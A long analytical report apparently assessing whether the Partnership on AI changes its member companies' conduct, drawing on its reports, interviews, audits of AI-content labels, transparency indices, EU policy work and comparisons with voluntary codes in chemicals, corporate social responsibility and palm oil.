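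A year later PAI criticised another tool that its founders apparently did not sell, a US government system called PATTERN that rated prisoners' risk. In March 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, told federal prisons to consider sending some inmates home because of COVID-19, but not to give priority to those whom PATTERN rated above "minimum" risk. An earlier version of PATTERN had given the "minimum" rating to 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men, according to PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

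In *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, Partnership on AI's staff objected that the tool predicted rearrest, mostly for minor crimes, and took no account of illnesses that made the virus more dangerous. A young inmate with diabetes and a history of small offences could therefore miss out. PAI published the brief in its staff's name and stated that it did not reflect the views of any particular member. This let the staff be blunter than they could be in a text that 30 partners had to discuss. The ACLU (2020) had already called Barr's reliance on PATTERN alarming in a letter to him published on 3 April.

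### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is a better test of PAI's independence, because several founders had products at stake. PAI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) came out of its workshops with partners and affected communities between September 2019 and January 2020.

The paper explains the technology well. A system turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a possible match if the score is above a threshold that people have chosen. A lower threshold gives the police more names, including those of more innocent people, while a higher one makes them more likely to miss the person they want. Even the highest possible score does not prove that two pictures show the same person.

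PAI left policy recommendations out of the paper's scope and instead listed questions for policymakers, such as whether another method would achieve the same goal and whether the people in a database had consented. It did not specify which answers should lead a city council to refuse a system, though a council that asked all the questions might well decide not to buy one. By contrast, PAI had earlier told governments that they could stop using bail scores.

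Some smaller choices also slightly favoured the sellers. PAI cited the ACLU coalition's call for a federal moratorium only in a footnote, next to statements about regulation from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon. To show why lawmakers need to understand the technology, it cited San Francisco's ban, which had accidentally made city employees' iPhones illegal. The mistake was real, but it meant that PAI's example of lawmaking gone wrong was a ban. PAI's definition of facial recognition also excluded software that guesses a person's race, gender or mood. Its reason, that such software does not identify anyone, was reasonable, but a law that copied the definition would not cover that software.

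Groups that wanted tougher action still found the project useful. In Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), a researcher at Amnesty International called PAI's meetings "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis". Access Now, then still a member, welcomed the paper's clear definitions and, in the same statement, called for "red lines" around uses that nobody should develop. PAI published this demand in the press release as one member's opinion but did not adopt it.

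Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, later told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance. Members also disagreed about facial recognition, while most of the experts PAI consulted agreed about bail tools. These explanations are plausible, but members may have disagreed partly because some of them sold the technology. Xiang had said that PAI chose criminal justice for its first report because people's liberty was at stake, which is also true when the police use facial recognition.

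PAI therefore took a firm position on two kinds of software that its founders did not sell and stayed neutral on one that they did. Ochigame's argument predicts this, though three cases are too few to prove it. Nobody has published PAI's drafts on facial recognition or any record of a vote on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether directors, company engineers or the staff kept a recommendation out.

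In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. Four months earlier, PAI had published a paper that did not call for such a pause. PAI could apparently have recommended one without asking for more than these two founders would accept, at least under pressure.

### Why Access Now joined and left

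Access Now was a member of PAI for about a year. It joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for human rights harms and to write recommendations that companies could follow in their daily work. It also thought that civil-society groups would make PAI's work more impartial. The hope of enforcement was unrealistic from the start because PAI had no enforcement power.

In its resignation letter of 13 October 2020, Access Now complained that it had not seen PAI change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". Access Now could observe only part of what the companies did. If a workshop had led Microsoft to change an internal review, for example, the group might never have heard of it. The complaint about consultation deserves more weight, because a prominent digital-rights group would probably have noticed if companies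 had started to consult groups like it regularly.

The letter's other main complaint was that PAI's publications could not match Access Now's demands. Access Now wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It wrote that "radically differing views" among PAI's members had led to work of little use to it. The members disagreed about aims, and a coalition that needs broad agreement and includes both Amazon and Access Now is unlikely to call for a ban, even if everyone argues honestly and nobody controls the staff. The complaint therefore does little to show that companies had captured PAI, though it strongly suggests that PAI was the wrong place to campaign for a ban.

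Access Now also wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI, but it gave no examples. According to VentureBeat, more than half of PAI's members at the time were non-profits. Access Now may have meant influence rather than numbers, but then it would have helped to describe a meeting or draft where civil society had less influence than before. The letter was polite, and Access Now thanked PAI for "a good learning experience".

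Lyons replied through VentureBeat that PAI was working closely with companies to change their behaviour, but had been running programmes for only two years and needed more time. She said that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. She mentioned work on fairness, accountability and transparency but declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check that example. She also cited the Deepfake Detection Challenge, in which companies such as Facebook and Microsoft had taken part.

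### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and several partners launched this contest in autumn 2019 to find software that could recognise AI-manipulated videos. Amazon gave $1 million in cloud-computing credits, VentureBeat reported. PAI set up a committee to help govern the contest. The committee's first members included WITNESS, the BBC, *The New York Times*, Facebook and Microsoft, according to WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*.

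The contest is weak evidence that PAI changed companies. Facebook was running it, so PAI did not have to persuade Facebook to take part. Letting an outside committee help govern the contest may have been a real concession, but the results don't show what difference the committee made. Meta AI reports that the organisers picked the winners by log loss, a measure that heavily penalises a program for being confident and wrong. Lower scores are better. The winner scored 0.428, while a program that rated every video as 50% likely to be fake would score 0.693. Log loss does not measure whether a journalist or human-rights worker could understand why a program had flagged a video.

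The contest is more useful as evidence about how PAI's agenda is set, because an advocacy group, WITNESS, helped put deepfakes on it. WITNESS began a campaign on deepfakes in 2018, according to Tech Policy Press. It also co-chaired a PAI expert group that spent a year on AI and media manipulation. In May 2019 WITNESS held a workshop in London with PAI and the BBC on how technology companies, the media and civil society could respond to AI-generated misinformation. The steering committee and the contest came later that year.

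Like WITNESS, Facebook wanted better ways to detect deepfakes, especially before the 2020 American election, so the two could cooperate without Facebook giving up a product. Access Now, however, was asking companies to stop selling something. The two groups' experiences suggest that non-company members can get a subject onto PAI's agenda when companies have their own reasons to work on it. They don't show what happens when an advocacy group proposes something that would be only a small burden on companies.

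In Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS credited the committee with letting civil society help shape the contest. He argued in the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* that companies had built social media without advice from human-rights defenders, which had contributed to harassment, misinformation and even violence. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz similarly argued there for consulting civil society before a system is finished.

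Both sources are promotional. PAI published one, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had given PAI $2.6 million since 2017, published the other. They explain why early consultation is a good idea more than they document what it achieved. Gregory's account still has some value as evidence, because WITNESS could easily have campaigned on deepfakes without PAI but chose to spend its limited staff time working with it.

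### What participants told Leibowicz

Leibowicz's interviews are the most systematic evidence from people who worked with PAI. She interviewed 13 people from the two projects she studied, the Deepfake Detection Challenge and PAI's later Synthetic Media Framework. Seven came from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. She also interviewed ten outside policymakers from North America and Europe. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a loose set of questions, and she sorted the answers into themes.

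All of her interviewees thought this kind of work went better when people trusted each other and understood each other's incentives. One media participant said that with enough trust "you can focus on solving problems, not taking corporate positions". A civil-society participant wanted conversations to start early and continue, so that people felt able to "stretch their institutional perspective". If they are right, some of PAI's influence comes from relationships that can't be seen in charters or tax returns. For example, a Google engineer who has known someone at WITNESS for three years may call them before a product launch.

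The interviews also give reasons for caution about trust. An industry participant was surprised by how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies, and described people as defending their "capitalistic interests". The same person realised "how loud money is" and how it could change priorities. A media participant complained that platforms and broadcasters guard every bit of their screen space, which makes it hard to agree on a standard label for AI-generated content. One policymaker dismissed voluntary commitments as "all bogus".

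Participants reported learning from the projects. A media participant concluded from the contest that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", apparently because people who make deepfakes can learn to evade them. Others came to think less of labels or watermarks. Deciding not to rely on an unreliable detector is a useful change for a news organisation, but the interviews do not show whether any company changed a product. Determining whether firms followed the Synthetic Media Framework requires outside checks.

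Leibowicz led both projects for PAI and knew several of the interviewees professionally. She did the study in her own time for a doctorate at Oxford, and PAI had no editorial control over it. She argues that her closeness gave her more detail and made people more candid. That is plausible for technical matters but less so for complaints about PAI, because a participant whose employer still works with PAI might hesitate to tell the leader of a project that companies had dominated it. She quotes participants under code numbers, which helps, but she knows who they are.

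Leibowicz mainly asked what people had learned about synthetic media and how to govern it, and she left how such coalitions handle power to future research. With only three civil-society participants, she could not have estimated how often advocates lose arguments to companies. She concentrated on people who had taken part in both projects, and several others declined to participate because of constraints from their employers.

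Neither Access Now nor the MIT Media Lab took part in the two projects, so the study could not include the critics whose accounts are best known. Disappointed groups tend to leave PAI more often than those that find it useful, so satisfied people will be easier to find among current partners whatever PAI does. Ito is an exception, because he complained in private but kept the Media Lab in PAI. Other partners may have done the same, and they would not show up in a list of members or a count of resignations.

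## Whether member companies follow the guidance

Two sets of guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI) are specific enough for outsiders to check whether companies follow at least part of them. One, the Synthetic Media Framework, covers AI-generated images, video and audio. The other covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies' own accounts of how they apply the Synthetic Media Framework are mostly encouraging, but auditors keep finding AI-generated posts without labels. For foundation models, PAI's researchers looked for a set of practices and found that companies rarely followed most of them.

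### What the framework's supporters report

PAI launched the Synthetic Media Framework in February 2023. The first supporters included Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, according to Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Supporters do not have to be PAI partners. TikTok, for example, is not on the partner list PAI published with its review of 2025.

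Supporters of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* endorse its recommendations and must write a case study about applying them. The recommendations on disclosure are the easiest to check. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is a signal in the file that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Adobe's case study, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, quotes a recommendation to "take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms". That wording sets no minimum, so a company could reasonably claim to have taken steps even if its system missed most AI-generated files.

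Eighteen supporters, eleven of them companies, wrote case studies in three rounds: ten in March 2024, five in November 2024 and three in 2025. They worked from Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template* (2024), which required them to describe their organisation, its role in the case and its objectives. The template suggested, but did not require, that they discuss internal or external tensions over the policy or product, though those answers might have been the most revealing part.

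PAI then published its own analyses. The first, *From Principles to Practices* (2024), draws lessons from 11 cases, one of which PAI had written itself. It relies on written accounts rather than product tests, and each supporter chose which example to write about.

The companies reported relevant practices. Adobe built both kinds of disclosure into Firefly, its image generator. OpenAI was adding disclosure to every image from its DALL-E generator, and TikTok had introduced new labelling policies, according to the Partnership on AI announcement of the first round. The second round dealt with harder problems, such as how to label photographs that are edited but not generated with AI, and whether people stop noticing labels when they see too many (Partnership on AI (2024)).

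In its case study, published by the Partnership on AI (PAI) as *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but argues that a bare "AI or not" label can make it harder for people to judge what to trust. PAI deserves some credit for publishing this. The case study also shows how hard it is to say that a supporter has broken the framework, because Google can leave an AI-edited image unlabelled and give a principled reason.

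### What PAI found about foundation models

The Partnership on AI published its guidance on foundation models in 2023. The guidance sorts recommendations by how capable a model is and how widely the company releases it. For example, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2024) recommends that the developer of a frontier model run experiments to look for new kinds of risk.

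In 2025 PAI checked how far companies had adopted the part of this guidance on documenting what happens after a model's release. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, divided the subject into four practices: sharing information about how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents, and sharing users' feedback. They split these into 18 activities and searched public information from 12 developers for evidence of each. They also asked the developers to check the facts, but Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond. Of these four, only OpenAI was on PAI's partner list, and it had a director on PAI's board.

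The ratings are as of November 2024. PAI left one activity, user surveys, unrated because developers may not be the right people to run them.

| Rating | Developers doing it, out of 12 | Number of activities | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 to 12 | 2 | Explaining how users can send feedback |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | 4 | Monitoring for incidents |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only partial efforts | 8 | Publishing usage statistics; reporting environmental effects |
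| None | 0 | 3 | Reporting incidents to a third party according to severity |

Developers were much more likely to collect information than to share it. Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback they could use to train their models. PAI published this finding even though it is awkward for a coalition that hopes to change what companies do.

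Pratt and Tanjaya counted an activity without judging how well the company did it, so a thin summary could count as much as a detailed one. But they relied on public evidence, so a company that shared incident reports privately might get no credit.

The report rates activities rather than companies, and the evidence on each developer is in a linked spreadsheet. Six of the 12 developers are on PAI's partner list: the Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the report's main example of good usage reporting is Anthropic, which is not on the list. Anthropic had published analyses of what people use its Claude models for, and PAI recommended that others build on them.

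PAI repeated the exercise in 2026, covering 19 activities and 13 developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information. Progress on reporting incidents was moderate among the leaders and limited elsewhere. On the summary page, the other companies' progress on usage information is "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so the difference between those two ratings is not very reliable. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

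### Audits of AI labels

Outsiders can test labeling more easily than incident reporting. An auditor can make an AI-generated image, post it and see whether a label appears.

In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise some images from Meta's AI tool that Instagram recognised.

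Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a broader test in September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect. The table shows these results next to the March figures that Rijsbosch and colleagues quote from Indicator.

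| Platform and owner | Owner's tie to PAI | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram (Meta) | Partner and framework supporter | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube (Google) | Partner and framework supporter | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | Framework supporter | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Neither | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In September, the three platforms whose owners support the framework all did better than X. But in March, Instagram did worst, while Pinterest, which is neither a partner nor one of the 18 supporters, was among the best. Support for the framework is a poor guide to performance, because there are so few platforms and their results changed so much between the two months.

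Perhaps more tellingly, TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both companies support the framework. OpenAI had put several kinds of signal into the files, including a C2PA record of their origin, and TikTok's policy is to detect such records. X labelled both files despite having no tie to the framework.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested platforms' detection by uploading their own files. To study what users usually see, they also collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with terms about AI. They examined 500 by hand and identified 75 deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that could pass as genuine. Of the 43 they found through searches on elections, security and similar subjects, only 14 had a platform label. The deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

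Forty-three posts are too few to rank the platforms, and the sample does not represent everything people see. The researchers counted content as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms may also find such fakes difficult to detect, especially if someone has removed the signals from the file. But the upload test shows that platforms also miss files with the signals intact.

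Labels can also be hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put some only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. Users who hide their use of AI may face few consequences. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that only a few platforms do more than apply automatic labels when users break disclosure rules.

### Scores for transparency and voluntary commitments

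Two academic studies allow a wider comparison between PAI's partners and other AI companies. Both cover conduct related to PAI's guidance, though neither was designed to test that guidance.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including a model's training data, risk tests and usage figures. The researchers asked companies for reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not supply one. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, and harder ones may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published.

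Five of the 13 companies in the index are PAI partners: IBM, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. The other four were in a middle group with Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek that averaged 36. The three lowest scorers, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, are not partners, but neither are Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may demand documentation that ordinary users never ask for. This seems to explain the ranking better than PAI membership does.

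The changes in scores since 2024 do not favour PAI's partners much either. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Amazon two. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their models and what effects the models had, which PAI had been asking them to publish.

The other study concerns promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at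 13%.

PAI's partners do better at first sight. The eight partners average 60% and the eight other companies 46%. But Wang and colleagues also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Five of those six are PAI partners. Separating the two memberships removes the apparent advantage:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PAI and the Forum | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 73% |
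| The Forum only | Anthropic | 80% |
| PAI only | Adobe, Apple, IBM | 39% |
| Neither | Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 41% |

These averages use PAI's partner list from its 2025 review and a score of 50% for Adobe. The study lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its group averages are consistent only with 50%. Using 36.7% would lower the "PAI only" average to 34%.

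The table suggests that belonging to PAI makes little difference to scores among companies of the same kind. It does not show that the Forum improves its members' conduct. Forum members build the most advanced models, which the White House mainly had in mind when it drew up the commitments, and they have large staffs to write documentation. Companies outside the Forum may score badly partly because some commitments hardly apply to them.

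Apple scored zero on marking AI-generated content, although it had models that produced such content. This is the most awkward result for PAI, because Apple employee Jerremy Holland chaired PAI's board when the scoring period ended. Apple signed the commitments only in July 2024, a year after the first companies, so it had less time to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues also counted only public evidence, and a secretive company may do more than it discloses.

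### Why a platform might label AI images

A company that already labels its AI-generated images can sign a framework that recommends labels, describe those labels in a case study and truthfully report that it follows the guidance, without changing what it does. Companies also help write the Partnership on AI's guidance, so a recommendation may describe what some of them were already doing or planned to do.

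In its case study, Adobe credits the framework with providing guidance on disclosure for Firefly. But Leibowicz recounts that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times* led an effort in 2020 to attach information about origin to images, and this effort later became C2PA. So Adobe was committed to disclosure three years before PAI launched the framework. The framework may still have helped, for instance by leading a product team to add a visible label as well as hidden metadata, but the case study alone does not show what Adobe would have done without it.

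Platforms had several other reasons to start labelling AI images:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | The Digital Services Act of 2022 lists labels as a way for very large platforms to reduce risks; the AI Act's duties began in August 2026 | The first law does not strictly require labels, and the second applies mainly to toolmakers and those who publish deepfakes |
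| Technical standards | TikTok and YouTube look for C2PA records, and Instagram for similar signals | A standard makes labels easier to apply but does not make a platform apply them |
| Users and customers | In surveys, users want labels on AI-generated content | People may engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason to avoid labels |
| Scandal and elections | Platforms adopted policies around 2019, before the 2020 US election | Public attention fades, while labels need constant work |
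| White House commitments | Large AI companies promised in July 2023 to develop ways of marking AI content | They had no penalties or system of monitoring |
| PAI | The framework recommended disclosure from February 2023, and Adobe credits it | The first policies and the work behind C2PA came earlier, and Pinterest labels images without being a supporter |

These causes may also work together. A scandal may persuade executives to act, a technical standard may make action practical, and PAI's meetings may help staff at different companies choose similar labels. In that case, no single cause explains the labels, and it is more useful to ask whether they would have appeared later, or in a worse form, without PAI.

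Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's uploads in March 2026 and 82% of those that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted in September. The tests used different files, but that does not seem to explain the whole improvement, because in September Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Meta had supported PAI's framework since at least 2024, so its decision to join cannot explain a change in the middle of 2026.

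The change coincides with new European rules. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidelines on which content counts as a deepfake, and on 2 August the AI Act began to require toolmakers to mark AI-generated files in a form that software can read. Better marking would make Instagram's task easier, even though the duty falls on the toolmakers. However, tools already on the market had until December to comply, so companies may have acted early or for other reasons. YouTube introduced a new detection system in May 2026, and a much higher share of the posts uploaded there that summer had AI labels.

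### Influence on laws and standards

Comparing partners with other companies could miss PAI's most important effect. If PAI improves a law or a technical standard, every company that has to follow it may change, including those that never joined. Partners and non-partners would then behave alike, and a researcher who only compared them would wrongly conclude that PAI had done nothing.

In PAI's progress report, Pratt and Tanjaya urged governments to consider binding rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, and cited the European Union's reporting requirements for online platforms as a precedent. This counts against the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge, that PAI exists to prevent legislation.

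PAI's strongest claim of this kind concerns the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. PAI reports in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it joined all four working groups, commented on several drafts and saw "most of our recommendations reflected in the finalized Code". It welcomes the Code's standard form for documenting models, its wider range of risks and its requirement for outside evaluations of some models.

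There is no good reason to doubt that PAI took part, but its influence is much harder to establish. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page reports nearly 1,000 participants, and independent experts chaired the drafting. Many participants probably asked for documentation and outside evaluations, so finding PAI's recommendations in the final text does not show that PAI put them there. PAI's article also does not match its recommendations to the changes they supposedly produced.

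PAI wanted the Code to protect outside evaluators from legal action and give more guidance on public disclosure, but according to the article it got neither. The Code requires developers to give information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models, but only encourages them to consider what they could tell the public. In its progress reports, PAI also found companies weakest on public disclosure.

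Companies had their own ways to influence the Code. A month before the Code's approval, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. A PAI member can support a recommendation in a working group and still oppose it in a private meeting with officials. Judging PAI's net effect on the Code would require comparing its submissions with those of its corporate partners.

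PAI also points to citations by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes technical standards and guidance. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* links to three NIST documents: drafts on synthetic content and on the misuse of foundation models, and a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. It also lists citations by the Department of Labor, the State Department and other US agencies. In its review of 2025, PAI says that a NIST report cited the progress report on foundation models, but does not name the NIST report.

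Readers can use the links to check that the citations exist, but neither annual review describes what NIST took from PAI's work. An agency may cite a source for a definition, as background or as one example among many. Only a citation attached to a particular recommendation would be good evidence that PAI had shaped it. Even then, companies could ignore the recommendation, because NIST's guidance on AI risk is voluntary, like PAI's. The European Code is a more promising place to look for influence, because signatories use it to show that they are obeying a law.

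## What older coalitions in other industries show

Chemical makers, palm-oil growers and clothing brands set up voluntary schemes years before the Partnership on AI (PAI) existed. In several of these industries, researchers have compared members with non-members over long periods. Most comparisons suggest that signing a code does little by itself, though some schemes with inspections did better.

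### A code that companies checked themselves

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry had a poor reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described procedures rather than results. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

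Executives from chemical firms ran the association. Each company graded its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. One was that peer pressure and shared know-how are enough to make members cut pollution faster than other companies. The other was that heavy polluters may join to improve their image and then do very little.

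King and Lenox could run the test because American plants have to report their toxic releases to the government. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

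The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more for their size and line of business. After 1990 they improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their study therefore gives good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

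Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported large reductions since joining. But after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them.

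The codes cover more than releases. Economists who followed plants until 2001 estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. Companies may have followed the parts of the codes that served them, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

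### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects its members' reactors. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. It also had few members, and they competed less than chemical companies do.

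Responsible Care later added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended the programme, saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added compulsory security measures with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited his research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

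Later evidence does not show that certification achieved much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. However, Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, cite an earlier version of that study for the claim that members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring started. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no measurable fall in accidents.

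One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan without confirming that it produces less waste. An audit of compliance with PAI's guidance could fail in the same way if it checked whether TikTok has a labelling policy but not whether labels appear.

The industry still reports its members' progress without comparing them with other chemical companies, so its figures do not show whether members did better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%.

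### Learning without enforcement

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, works more like PAI. It asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Each company's chief executive signs a letter and the company reports on its progress every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports. John Ruggie, who helped design it, called its core a "learning forum" in which companies submit case studies for others to discuss, in the hope that good practices will drive out bad ones. PAI uses case studies about synthetic media in much the same way.

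The Compact expels companies mainly for failing to file their reports. It removed 657 for this reason in 2014, according to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants*. Groups such as Amnesty International and Greenpeace had long complained that its enforcement was weak, and the Compact answered that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies, as Common Dreams (2011) reported. But UN inspectors found that it lacked adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring. A company that polluted a river but reported every year on its recycling would have remained a member unless someone complained. The Common Dreams article also quotes a critic, Bart Slob, who objected that the Compact's board had many business representatives and very little room for charities or UN member states.

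Berliner and Prakash examined 2,950 large American firms between 2000 and 2010, of which 42 joined the Compact. They assessed the firms' social and environmental records using ratings sold to investors. The ratings count "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human-rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses in the supply chain. Most strengths are cheap to acquire, while removing a concern can be expensive.

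Berliner and Prakash mainly use difference-in-differences, which compares how members changed after joining with how non-members changed over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns. In one version of the analysis, members gained concerns without gaining strengths. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided costly ones.

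This conclusion relies on only 42 companies, which already had more strengths and more concerns than others before they joined. Raters may also have looked harder at companies that had just joined a UN programme. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for that and still found more concerns among members, but the result was less certain, and their analysis did not control for every fixed difference between firms. It is safer to conclude that members did not improve on the expensive problems than to conclude that joining made them worse.

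Other findings on the Compact are more favourable. A research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2020) reports that private firms had significantly fewer negative incidents after they signed. In the thesis *United Nations Global Compact*, signatories scored higher than other companies and improved modestly after joining, but non-signatories improved faster. Comparing scores at a single point in time would have missed the non-signatories' faster improvement and made the Compact look more effective.

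### Forests and the counterfactual

Palm oil offers a more encouraging example of a voluntary scheme. The conservation charity WWF and several companies set up the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in 2004. Its members include growers, traders, retailers, banks and charities. To be certified, growers must pass yearly independent audits and must not have cleared primary forest for new planting since November 2005.

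*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data for 2001 to 2015 to compare certified plantations with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation from an estimated 9.8% a year to 6.6%. It had no detectable effect on the clearing of forest on peatland, which stores a great deal of carbon, and there was no convincing evidence that it reduced fires.

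Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification saved about 21 square kilometres of forest. Plantations on Sumatra and in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, lost nearly 23,900 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015. The area saved was small because growers mostly certified old plantations with little forest left. By 2015 certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38% for uncertified ones. About 97% of the loss on certified plantations came before they began the certification process.

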